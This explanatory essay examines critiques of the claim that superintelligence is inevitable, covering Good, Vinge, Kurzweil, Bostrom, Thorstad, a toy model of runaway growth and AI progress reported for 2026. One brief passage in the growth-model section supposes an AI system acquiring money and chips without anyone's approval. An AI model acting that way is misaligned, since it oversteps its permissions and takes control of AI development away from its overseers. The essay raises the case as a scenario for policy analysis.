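# Superintelligence as destiny: critiques of transhumanist inevitability and the case for political choice

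## Transhumanism, superintelligence and technological determinism

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go far beyond their present biological and mental limits. Its supporters hope for much longer lives, an end to involuntary suffering, and minds more capable than any that evolution has produced. Historians usually credit the biologist Julian Huxley with the word, and an organised movement grew around the philosopher Max More in southern California from the late 1980s. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats a 1990 definition in which transhumanists seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its current human form.

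The transhumanist movement was always small. James Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, puts the membership of its main association at about 5,000 in 2007. But its ideas spread beyond its members. Alexander Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, finds them among Silicon Valley's technology billionaires, and adds that many people who think this way refuse the label.

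One of those ideas is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain. Chess programs have beaten world champions since 1997 but do not qualify because their skill is narrow, a contrast Salvador Pueyo (2018) draws in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. Many transhumanists, and many people who build AI, speak of superintelligence as coming whatever anyone decides. Critics answer that this presents choices about money, law and power as a fact of nature.

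The related term "singularity" causes much confusion. It means a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict human affairs any longer. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* adds that the change takes a decade at most once it starts. Max More prefers a looser sense, a "surge" into a posthuman era that is quick by historical standards but has no single moment of rupture. Superintelligence could arrive without a singularity in the strict sense if the machines improved slowly enough for people to follow.

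### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about superintelligence tend to slide between four different claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible. No law of nature rules it out.
2. Superintelligence is likely. Given what people will probably do, someone will probably build it.
3. Superintelligence will come whatever people now decide.
4. People ought to welcome it.

The inevitability claim is that superintelligence will come whatever people now decide. This claim can be false even if all the other statements are true.

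"Likely" and "inevitable" are the easiest to confuse, since both sound like confident forecasts. A forecast of likelihood averages over the things people might do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 95 per cent chance that governments leave AI developers alone and a 5 per cent chance that they impose a working ban. If superintelligence arrives with probability 0.9 without the ban and 0.1 with it, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. A forecaster could correctly report 86 per cent even though a ban would cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Nearly all of the 86 per cent depends on a guess that governments will leave developers alone. The inevitability claim is true only if the probability stays close to 1 whatever governments do, even if they impose the ban.

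Real forecasts have the same ambiguity. Pueyo cites a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median AI expert gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. These forecasts are as much about what funders and legislators will do as about what machines will be able to do, and the percentages do not separate the two. Progress in AI since then is strong evidence about what is possible and likely, but weaker evidence about what would happen under decisions nobody has made yet.

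The inevitability claim can be tested only if it also specifies a date and the circumstances it covers. Nobody thinks superintelligence would be developed if civilisation ended, so the claim must be that it will be developed whatever laws, budgets, treaties or other measures people could realistically adopt. "Sooner or later" is also a much weaker claim than "by 2045". Technological restraint means deciding to delay, abandon or forbid a technology that could be developed. A defender who says only "sooner or later" has already allowed for delay, and a delay of fifty years would matter a great deal to anyone alive now.

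Whether to welcome superintelligence is a separate question from whether it is inevitable. In AI debates, accelerationism is the position that development should go as fast as possible and that restraint does harm. Urging people to hurry makes little sense if nothing anyone does can alter the result. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, by contrast, believed in inevitability without welcoming the outcome, as he felt certain that AI would eventually cause "mega-deaths".

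### Which transhumanists think it certain

The libertarian wing came first. More and a fellow graduate student, T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, both named after an invented opposite of entropy. They drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand for their belief that free markets produce order by themselves, and they saw the state as a threat to self-improvement. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) reports a poll of the Extropian email list from early 2002, in which 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. The respondents' average guess for the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" was 2017, though 21 per cent expected no such event.

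Some Extropians not only predicted when superintelligence would arrive but also believed it was inevitable. The roboticist Hans Moravec, a member of their board, dismissed a question about the social effects of intelligent robots by saying, "It doesn't matter what people do". In this view, humans would fall away like a spent rocket stage.

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a written exchange, More called a rapid passage to a posthuman condition highly likely but added, "I do not see it as inevitable." He thought it would take hard work and some luck, and that a war fought with biological weapons or a cultural revolt against change could stop it. He also worried that believing in destiny makes people passive. He had met advocates of radical life extension who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. He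 called people who wait for rescue in this way "Passive Singularitarians". Kurzweil also disliked passivity, but he replied that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible". *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical essay from 2025, sums up Kurzweil's position as a singularity that is "not just likely but inevitable".

A reply to Hughes in The New Atlantis, a journal wary of transhumanism, complained that he had criticised technological fatalism without explaining why it appeals to so many transhumanists. Hughes offers part of an explanation elsewhere. If the singularity will arrive by itself, it requires no collective action, so people who distrust government can look forward to an enormous social change that no government has to organise. This is a plausible explanation of the idea's appeal, though it has no bearing on whether the idea is true. More does not fit it well, because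 he was a libertarian who wanted the posthuman future but denied that it was guaranteed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the movement in a more cautious direction. In the late 1990s, he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association as a more academic and politically mixed alternative to the Extropians. In 2001 he published an essay on how humanity might die out or lose most of what it values, whether suddenly or slowly. Such concerns later contributed to longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future are a key moral priority of our time. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, quotes Bostrom's 2009 warning that it is "far from a conceptual truth" that greater technological capability makes things go better.

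The movement's founding document reflects the change. The first version of the Transhumanist Declaration, from 1998, opened with the prediction that humanity "will be radically changed by technology", and it argued that openness to new technology works better than bans. The board rewrote it in 2009, at Bostrom's urging. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (2009), issued under the association's new name, Humanity+, says only that humanity "stands to be profoundly affected". It describes both good and bad futures as "possible scenarios" and omits the passage against bans.

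Hughes represents a third variety, which he called democratic transhumanism and later technoprogressivism. He wants public health insurance to cover enhancement, regulators to test it for safety, and a welfare state to support people whose work machines take over. IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?*, from the institute that Hughes and Bostrom founded, presents technological progress and democracy as joint requirements. Hughes says plainly that neither is inevitable. His surveys of the association's members found left-wing transhumanists outnumbering libertarians and conservatives by two to one, and only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050. Hughes took part in the movement's quarrels, so these figures should be treated with some care, but they are evidence against treating transhumanism and the inevitability claim as one doctrine. According to both Hughes and Thomas,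 however, libertarians with money from the investor Peter Thiel took over the association's board from 2009.

### Determinism, depoliticisation and imaginaries

Technological determinism is the family of claims that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. A person can hold the first idea without the second, and Hughes (2002) comes close to doing so in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*. He writes that technologies "do not determine power relations" but open new ground on which people organise and fight, so society has no fixed adjustment to make. Two sentences later he urges the left to engage with new technologies because they "will most likely not be stopped". This is a forecast of likelihood, but it has the same effect on his argument as a claim of inevitability, because it rules out refusal and leaves only the terms of acceptance to discuss.

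Belief in unstoppable progress is much older than computers and is not confined to one political camp. In a book published posthumously in 1795, the Marquis de Condorcet wrote that the progress of the human mind was now "independent of any power that might wish to halt it". Hughes traces this belief from Condorcet through Auguste Comte to the Marxists, and compares the singularity with the Marxist revolution because believers in each expect technology to cause a sudden break, after which prediction is pointless.

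Academics now use "determinism" mostly to dismiss one another, but some versions of it are defensible. Economic and military competition may well push societies towards similar machines over centuries and across whole continents, though those societies may still have wide freedom over what a particular laboratory builds in a particular decade. How defensible determinism is depends largely on the scale, and predictions about superintelligence usually concern years or decades.

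Depoliticisation is the removal of a matter from public dispute and decision by presenting it as necessary, natural or purely technical. A textbook example is the slogan "there is no alternative", which Margaret Thatcher used to defend her market reforms in 1980s Britain. Voters who accept the slogan may still resent the reforms, but they see no other option to vote for, and deciding who should bear the costs becomes a management task instead of an election issue. Pueyo, who works in ecology and ecological economics, describes a wider pattern in which neoliberal governments hand decisions to markets, following Hayek's argument that markets process information better than any conscious plan. Pueyo sees something similar in the literature on superintelligence. Writers there mostly treat the danger as a failure to program the right goals, "a technical rather than a political challenge", and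 seldom question the economic system in which firms develop the machines.

It is reasonable to call an outcome inevitable when it is. An engineer who warns a town council that a bridge is about to fall does not take a legitimate choice away from anyone. Critics who object that claims of inevitability depoliticise superintelligence therefore have to show both that it is open to political choice and that these claims discourage people from choosing.

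Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, coined the term sociotechnical imaginary for a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable social order that people hope to reach through science and technology. Such a vision is performed through budgets, speeches and televised launches, so a private daydream does not count. The Apollo programme is a fair example. Max More told Kurzweil that he watched the first moon landing at the age of five, followed every later launch, and grew up thinking of space as the frontier. He was a child in another country, yet he adopted the future that a government had presented. Nobody in 1961 supposed that the moon landing would happen by itself, so an imaginary can have this kind of influence without anyone thinking it inevitable.

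### The critics

The best-known early opponents of transhumanism were defenders of human nature such as Francis Fukuyama, who called it the world's most dangerous idea. They mainly dispute the claim that people ought to welcome the posthuman future. Most objections to the claim that this future is inevitable come from other critics.

Scholars in science and technology studies examine how technology and society shape each other, and they distrust accounts that treat machines as arriving from outside society. Thomas draws on Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, who fault transhumanists in *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011) for imagining a lone individual choosing enhancements, when people live within technical systems too complex for anyone to steer through individual choices.

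Critics in political theory focus on power. Thomas argues that transhumanists treat technology as a neutral instrument and neglect the capitalist economy that determines which technologies get built. Dale Carrico coined the word "technoprogressive" and later advised progressives against any alliance with transhumanists. He called belief in progress as a natural force a "self-congratulatory fable" of the powerful. Several of these critics want an alternative social order in which people would develop or refuse technology under different arrangements of ownership, decision-making and purpose. Pueyo proposes degrowth, a planned move away from economic expansion as a goal.

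Writers in AI ethics start from the people whom existing systems harm, and object that speculation about future machines draws money and attention away from them. Some also doubt that the machines are intelligent. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", programs that stitch together likely sequences of words. Critics who rely on this argument about what is possible or likely tie their case to the state of the technology, which has advanced considerably since then. The objection about present harms does not depend on that argument. James O'Sullivan, who works in the digital humanities, writes of "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025.

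One can reject the claim that superintelligence is inevitable and still think it possible. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, which comes from the technoprogressive side of the transhumanist movement, lists "Singularity Timescale Determinism" and "Singularity Outcome Determinism" among the mistakes of enthusiasts. It also accuses critics of using those mistakes as an excuse to ignore the whole subject. The accusation is fair against anyone who thinks that refuting the inevitability of superintelligence also refutes its possibility.

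Some of the people who most fear superintelligence also strongly reject the idea that it is destined. In *On Inevitability*, a personal blog post, Borretti likens building it to drinking poison and calls the notion that history requires humanity to do so "a preposterous superstition". Borretti argues that the trends people cite as proof would equally support other futures, such as mind uploading or human enhancement, so they don't show that superintelligence is the one that has to happen.

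## How a trend in computing becomes a prediction of destiny

Most arguments that superintelligence is inevitable combine two ideas. One is that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid series of improvements. The other is that such a machine is bound to arrive because computers have improved so steadily for so long.

### From "could" to "will"

The first idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought the first such machine would be the last invention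 people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Good argued that if somebody builds the machine, the explosion follows. He separately judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build it within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his date but not against his claim about what would follow. He also opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, which assumes that people might build it late or never.

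In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. "Based largely on this trend", he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

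A trend in computing becomes a prediction of destiny when people leave out the condition "if research continues." A curve of past hardware performance shows what engineers achieved with funding from companies and governments. Anyone who extends the curve to 2030 assumes that the funding and the work will continue, but the graph does not show that assumption.

Vinge considered how the forecast might fail. A minority of researchers suspected that the brain had up to ten orders of magnitude more computing power than the machines of 1992. If they were right, he thought, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and the singularity might never happen. He returned to the subject in a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

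Vinge thought deliberate refusal was much less likely to prevent the singularity than technical failure. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government is in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an advantage that a country that bans it merely lets someone else get it first. This is a claim about how rivals behave, and a steady curve in hardware is no evidence for it. Vinge then softened the claim slightly. He wrote that people are "the initiators" and can set the starting conditions, much as a small disturbance decides how an avalanche begins. They still have no influence over whether the singularity happens.

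### Kurzweil's missing variable

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded speech recognition and text scanning companies, tried to turn the trend into a law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

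The trend had also continued through several changes of technology, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and a new one took over. Kurzweil therefore expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end by 2019 but the wider trend to continue. This is a better argument than extending a single curve, because it gives a reason why growth might continue after any particular kind of hardware stops improving.

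The weak point is in his equations. Let W stand for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N for spending on computation. Kurzweil assumes that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use. With k combining his constants, that gives

dW/dt = k · N · W

Knowledge therefore grows at the proportional rate k·N, where N is spending. If people double their spending, knowledge grows twice as fast, and if they spend nothing, it stops growing. Kurzweil then makes N an exponential function of time, so the growth rate also rises exponentially. But N now depends only on the date. A recession or a law cannot change it, so the model cannot show what would happen if people decided to spend less.

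Kurzweil expected the spending because of what he had seen at his speech-recognition company, where each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not give away the one before that. He concluded that anyone who wanted to stop the process would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". He said his forecast was based on economic forces, not destiny.

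That is a good explanation of why firms keep improving their products, and it supports a forecast that they will continue while markets reward them. It does not justify Kurzweil's later phrase, "the inevitable emergence" of computers that exceed the human brain. Kurzweil himself thought people could refuse some technologies. He thought it futile to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, but he endorsed a guideline that its engineers agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

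### A toy model of runaway growth

Good's feedback and Kurzweil's spending both fit into one simple equation. Let A be the capability of AI systems, starting at 1, and suppose that AI now does the research that improves AI. Capability then grows at a proportional rate of

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^s

Here c is the pace of research at the start, and s measures whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. The value of s is positive when better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down, and negative when the slowdown is larger.

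Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^s, so each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the one before. With s = 0.2, that factor is 0.87, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. At that point the equation gives infinite capability, which means the model no longer describes anything. With s = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the total time has no limit and capability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

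| s | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | after 7.7 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years | none |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years | none |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of s and capability has no agreed unit. But they show that superintelligence might not require a runaway, since even the slowest case produces a thousandfold gain in twenty years.

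The value of c matters just as much. If people halve c at the start, every doubling takes twice as long, and the runaway with s = 0.2 comes after 15.4 years. If c falls by half every year, capability never reaches three times its starting level, because there is too little research for the feedback to amplify, even though the feedback is as strong as before.

In practice, c depends on chips, electricity, salaries and research budgets. Companies decide how much to buy, and governments tax, subsidise and regulate them. The history of Moore's law shows how much these decisions matter. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), cites an economics study that found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law survived because the industry put in vastly more labour and capital, so much of the smooth curve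 that Vinge and Kurzweil admired reflected rising budgets.

A defender of inevitability can reply that c rises with A, because more capable AI earns more money, which investors put into more computing. This is plausible, and it makes high spending a reasonable forecast. But people still have to decide to spend the profits on data centres, and taxes, permits and export rules can change those decisions.

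A harder case would be an AI system that obtained money and chips without anyone's approval, because people would then no longer set c. If that can happen, decisions made beforehand matter more, because people could later lose the ability to choose.

### How fast could it go?

Thorstad disputes the growth rates behind the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. For the sake of argument, he grants that machines may approach human intelligence. He takes Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a leading defence of the hypothesis. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Once the machine does most of the work, this model has roughly s = 1, a far stronger feedback than in the example above. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary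 claim needs extraordinary evidence.

Evidence from other fields mostly suggests that progress gets harder as research continues. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

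Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up progress. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits slow progress in chips too, because transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars and take a long time to build.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

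That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The case from declining research productivity is stronger, but it doesn't establish whether s is positive or negative either. Human researchers take decades to train, whereas a company with enough chips can copy an AI researcher at once, and more researchers may make up for harder problems. Thorstad has shown that a large positive s needs evidence its defenders have not supplied, but he has not shown that s is negative.

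His warning against extrapolating from past trends is more convincing. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model implied that, if the pattern continued, the population would become infinite in 2026. That year is almost over, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth slowed because people had fewer children, a change that fitting curves to earlier data would not have revealed.

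All of these objections concern speed. Someone could accept every one of them and still believe that superintelligence will arrive slowly and certainly.

### Forecasts with nobody in them

Other critics object that forecasts of AI leave out the people who would react to it. In the philosophy paper *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) examines two scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He finds both "largely technologically deterministic". He argues that they include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but almost none of the feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, new laws or revolts. He also mentions a mathematical model of self-improving AI built on the assumption of "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

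Jedlička's alternative is a "social singularity", a sharp break in society that people cause because they expect superintelligence. Predicting a technological singularity could therefore prevent it, because people might regulate AI so heavily, or fight over it so bitterly, that no one ever builds superintelligence.

His criticism does not cover all AI scenarios. He credits a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues with taking the rivalry between the United States and China into account. His criticism may also be unfair to the two scenarios he examines, because a warning often describes what will happen if nobody responds, and a writer who hopes to provoke a response has good reason to leave it out. His historical evidence is also limited. One of his main examples, the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, shows that people resist technology but not that they succeed.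 He concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) recommends an alternative to deterministic thinking about the future. boyd defines determinism as reasoning of the form "if x, then y", in which building a given technology must lead to a given outcome. Critics of technology reason this way as often as enthusiasts do. The claim that social media will destroy democracy is as deterministic as the claim that it will bring the world together.

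Even if no future is inevitable, some are much likelier than others. In boyd's view, a new technology or law shifts the probabilities. A bridge between two cities makes some kinds of life there easier and others harder without determining any of them. Doctors routinely think this way. They choose a treatment that improves a particular patient's odds, watch what happens and adjust. boyd wants the same approach to AI, and complains that hardly anyone has built ways to track whether the predicted disruptions are occurring.

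A careful believer in inevitability can accept all of boyd's reasoning and still say that no realistic policy would shift the odds much. A critic needs evidence about particular policies to answer that.

boyd also sees some use in determinism. Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who studied scientists and engineers at NASA, found that teams on space missions talk about their plans as if the future were settled, and that this helps teams to work together through years of uncertain funding. NASA, however, has budgets and politicians to hold it back, and boyd sees fewer such checks on AI companies.

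### The record of 2026

Many critics have preferred to argue more simply that the machines will never come. O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025 that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, and that the date keeps slipping. He thinks the delay helps the industry, because a machine twenty years away is close enough to attract investment but too distant for anyone to be held to account.

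The complaint was fair about Good, whose deadline passed with the end of the twentieth century. It was less fair about Vinge, whose deadline is still four years away, and the events of 2026 have made the complaint much harder to defend. In March the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. People could solve every environment, but the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version, and 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

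Mathematics changed just as quickly. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in a post called *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November.

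None of this is yet an AI that outperforms people at everything, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. But critics can no longer base their argument on the assumption that the technology will disappoint.

The record provides less evidence about whether AI is now speeding up its own development, which s measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" on the schedule it had set a year earlier. The system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

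A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that the company's agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The results were very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. This kind of unevenness produces Thorstad's bottlenecks, and OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for coding and experiments suggest. Coding agents are also expensive, with some researchers running up bills of $23,000 a day.

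Google DeepMind gave a different account. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily. One new model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation. In the toy model, this account corresponds to a higher c and an s near zero. By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

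The two companies measured different things, so both reports could be right. An agent can finish twice as many tasks without doubling the pace of research if people or chips still limit the slowest steps.

Well-informed people infer very different dates from this evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel's date has moved closer, contrary to O'Sullivan's pattern.

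The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Others, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, think institutions will hold back AI's effects regardless of what the machines can do.

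### Why an early date makes choice more urgent

Even if Patel is right about 2030, the date depends on companies and governments sticking to their plans to build as much computing capacity as they can.

An early date does change how much a decision can achieve. In the toy model with s = 0.2, halving c at the start postpones the runaway by 7.7 years. Halving it after five years postpones the runaway by only 2.7 years, and halving it after seven years by less than nine months. People who expect superintelligence soon have the strongest reason to decide about it now, but they often treat an early date as proof that the decision isn't theirs to make.

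Cheaper computing also makes restraint harder. If $1,000 buys twice as many calculations each year, as Kurzweil found, a law that capped spending at a fixed sum would let the amount of computing double each year. Any such limit would have to tighten over time, and more and more people could afford to break it. Believers in inevitability can fairly point to this difficulty, and it would take actual policies to answer it.

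Critics sometimes read inevitability into statements that don't imply it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accuses many leading proponents of AI of treating superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as inevitable. It cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". Altman was claiming that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and people can decide not to build something they know how to build.

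According to OpenAI's September report, people at the company still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. The report says the benefits of automated research do not mean that rapid self-improvement is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and it makes going ahead conditional on human control and "informed democratic choices". One of the companies closest to building the machine has thus restored the condition that Vinge dropped in 1993, while keeping the target of March 2028.

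## The argument that inventions come in a fixed order

Someone can reject every forecast of when superintelligence will arrive and still believe that it will. On this view, each invention depends on earlier ones, and once people have the parts for the next, somebody will put them together. Laws and protests may delay the process, but they cannot change its outcome.

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives the idea a careful form, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one that the laws of physics and the limits of materials allow. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important basic", which makes the claim bolder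 than Bostrom's.

His reason is that research in one area makes other areas easier. If funders neglect a capability, general progress may still open an indirect route to it, or make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. Étienne Fortier-Dubois gives an example in *The Universal Tech Tree*, an article in Asterisk magazine on the history of invention. Nobody trying to prevent the discovery of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, would have thought to ban Scotch tape, but physicists used the tape, invented in 1930, to extract graphene in 2004.

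Bostrom saw two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people worked on it, or people might continue research in general but never develop a particular technology that they could have developed. The conjecture assumes that this second outcome, permanent technological restraint, will not happen, so nobody can use it to prove that restraint must fail.

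### What "eventually" leaves open

If the conjecture is true and superintelligence is possible, superintelligence will eventually arrive under any policies that allow research in general to continue. But the date could still vary widely with policy. To use invented numbers, superintelligence could arrive in 2032 if governments leave developers alone and in 2150 if they enforce a treaty restricting its development, and the conjecture would hold in both cases. People who call superintelligence inevitable usually mean that policy would change the date very little, and they need separate evidence for that.

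Saying that people will "eventually" achieve something also leaves open who will do it and with what kind of machine. People first flew in balloons in 1783 and in powered aeroplanes in 1903, and the two inventions had almost nothing in common except that they got people into the air.

The rules and circumstances matter at least as much. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller compares the countries that left the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern distant territories forever, so their independence was predictable. But the United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. An observer in 1750 could have predicted that all of them would become independent and still missed nearly everything that mattered to the people who lived through it.

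Bostrom agrees with much of this. He writes that the results of technological completion may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and culture, people's choices, and chance. He adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it.

Ten years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn contains one and research continues, people will eventually draw it, and they cannot put it back. He imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard can persuade his colleagues not to publish only by explaining the danger, which spreads the secret, and other physicists will work it out anyway.

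A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, so understanding the principle is not enough. How far the spread of an idea makes a machine unavoidable depends on what else the machine requires. The most capable AI systems still require enormous data centres, which makes them more like the real bomb than the imaginary one, though less so as computing gets cheaper. Bostrom argues that a world with a black ball in the urn would need far stronger policing and global governance, and he does not conclude that people should give in.

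### The Mechanize essay

The best-known recent case for a fixed order comes from the founders of the start-up Mechanize. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people's choices now make little difference to which technologies humanity ends up with, what form they take or which comes first. It compares civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

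The founders start with simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that the discoveries needing explanation were those made only once. The founders see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

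The founders next argue that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, the number zero, money, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. The founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They then discuss technologies that people have managed to restrict, such as nuclear power. Governments could hold it back, they argue, because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job, but no government can hold back a technology that has no substitute and gives its adopters a quick, overwhelming advantage. They put AI in this category because a machine can in principle do any task. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that companies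 will build AI that replaces workers entirely, and that the only choice left is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

Full automation of work does not require superintelligence, since a machine could do every job as well as a person without greatly exceeding the best people. But if the argument works for machines that replace workers, it should work at least as well for machines that outperform everyone. The argument also does not depend on full automation arriving early. Erdil, one of the founders, expects it later than many people in the industry do.

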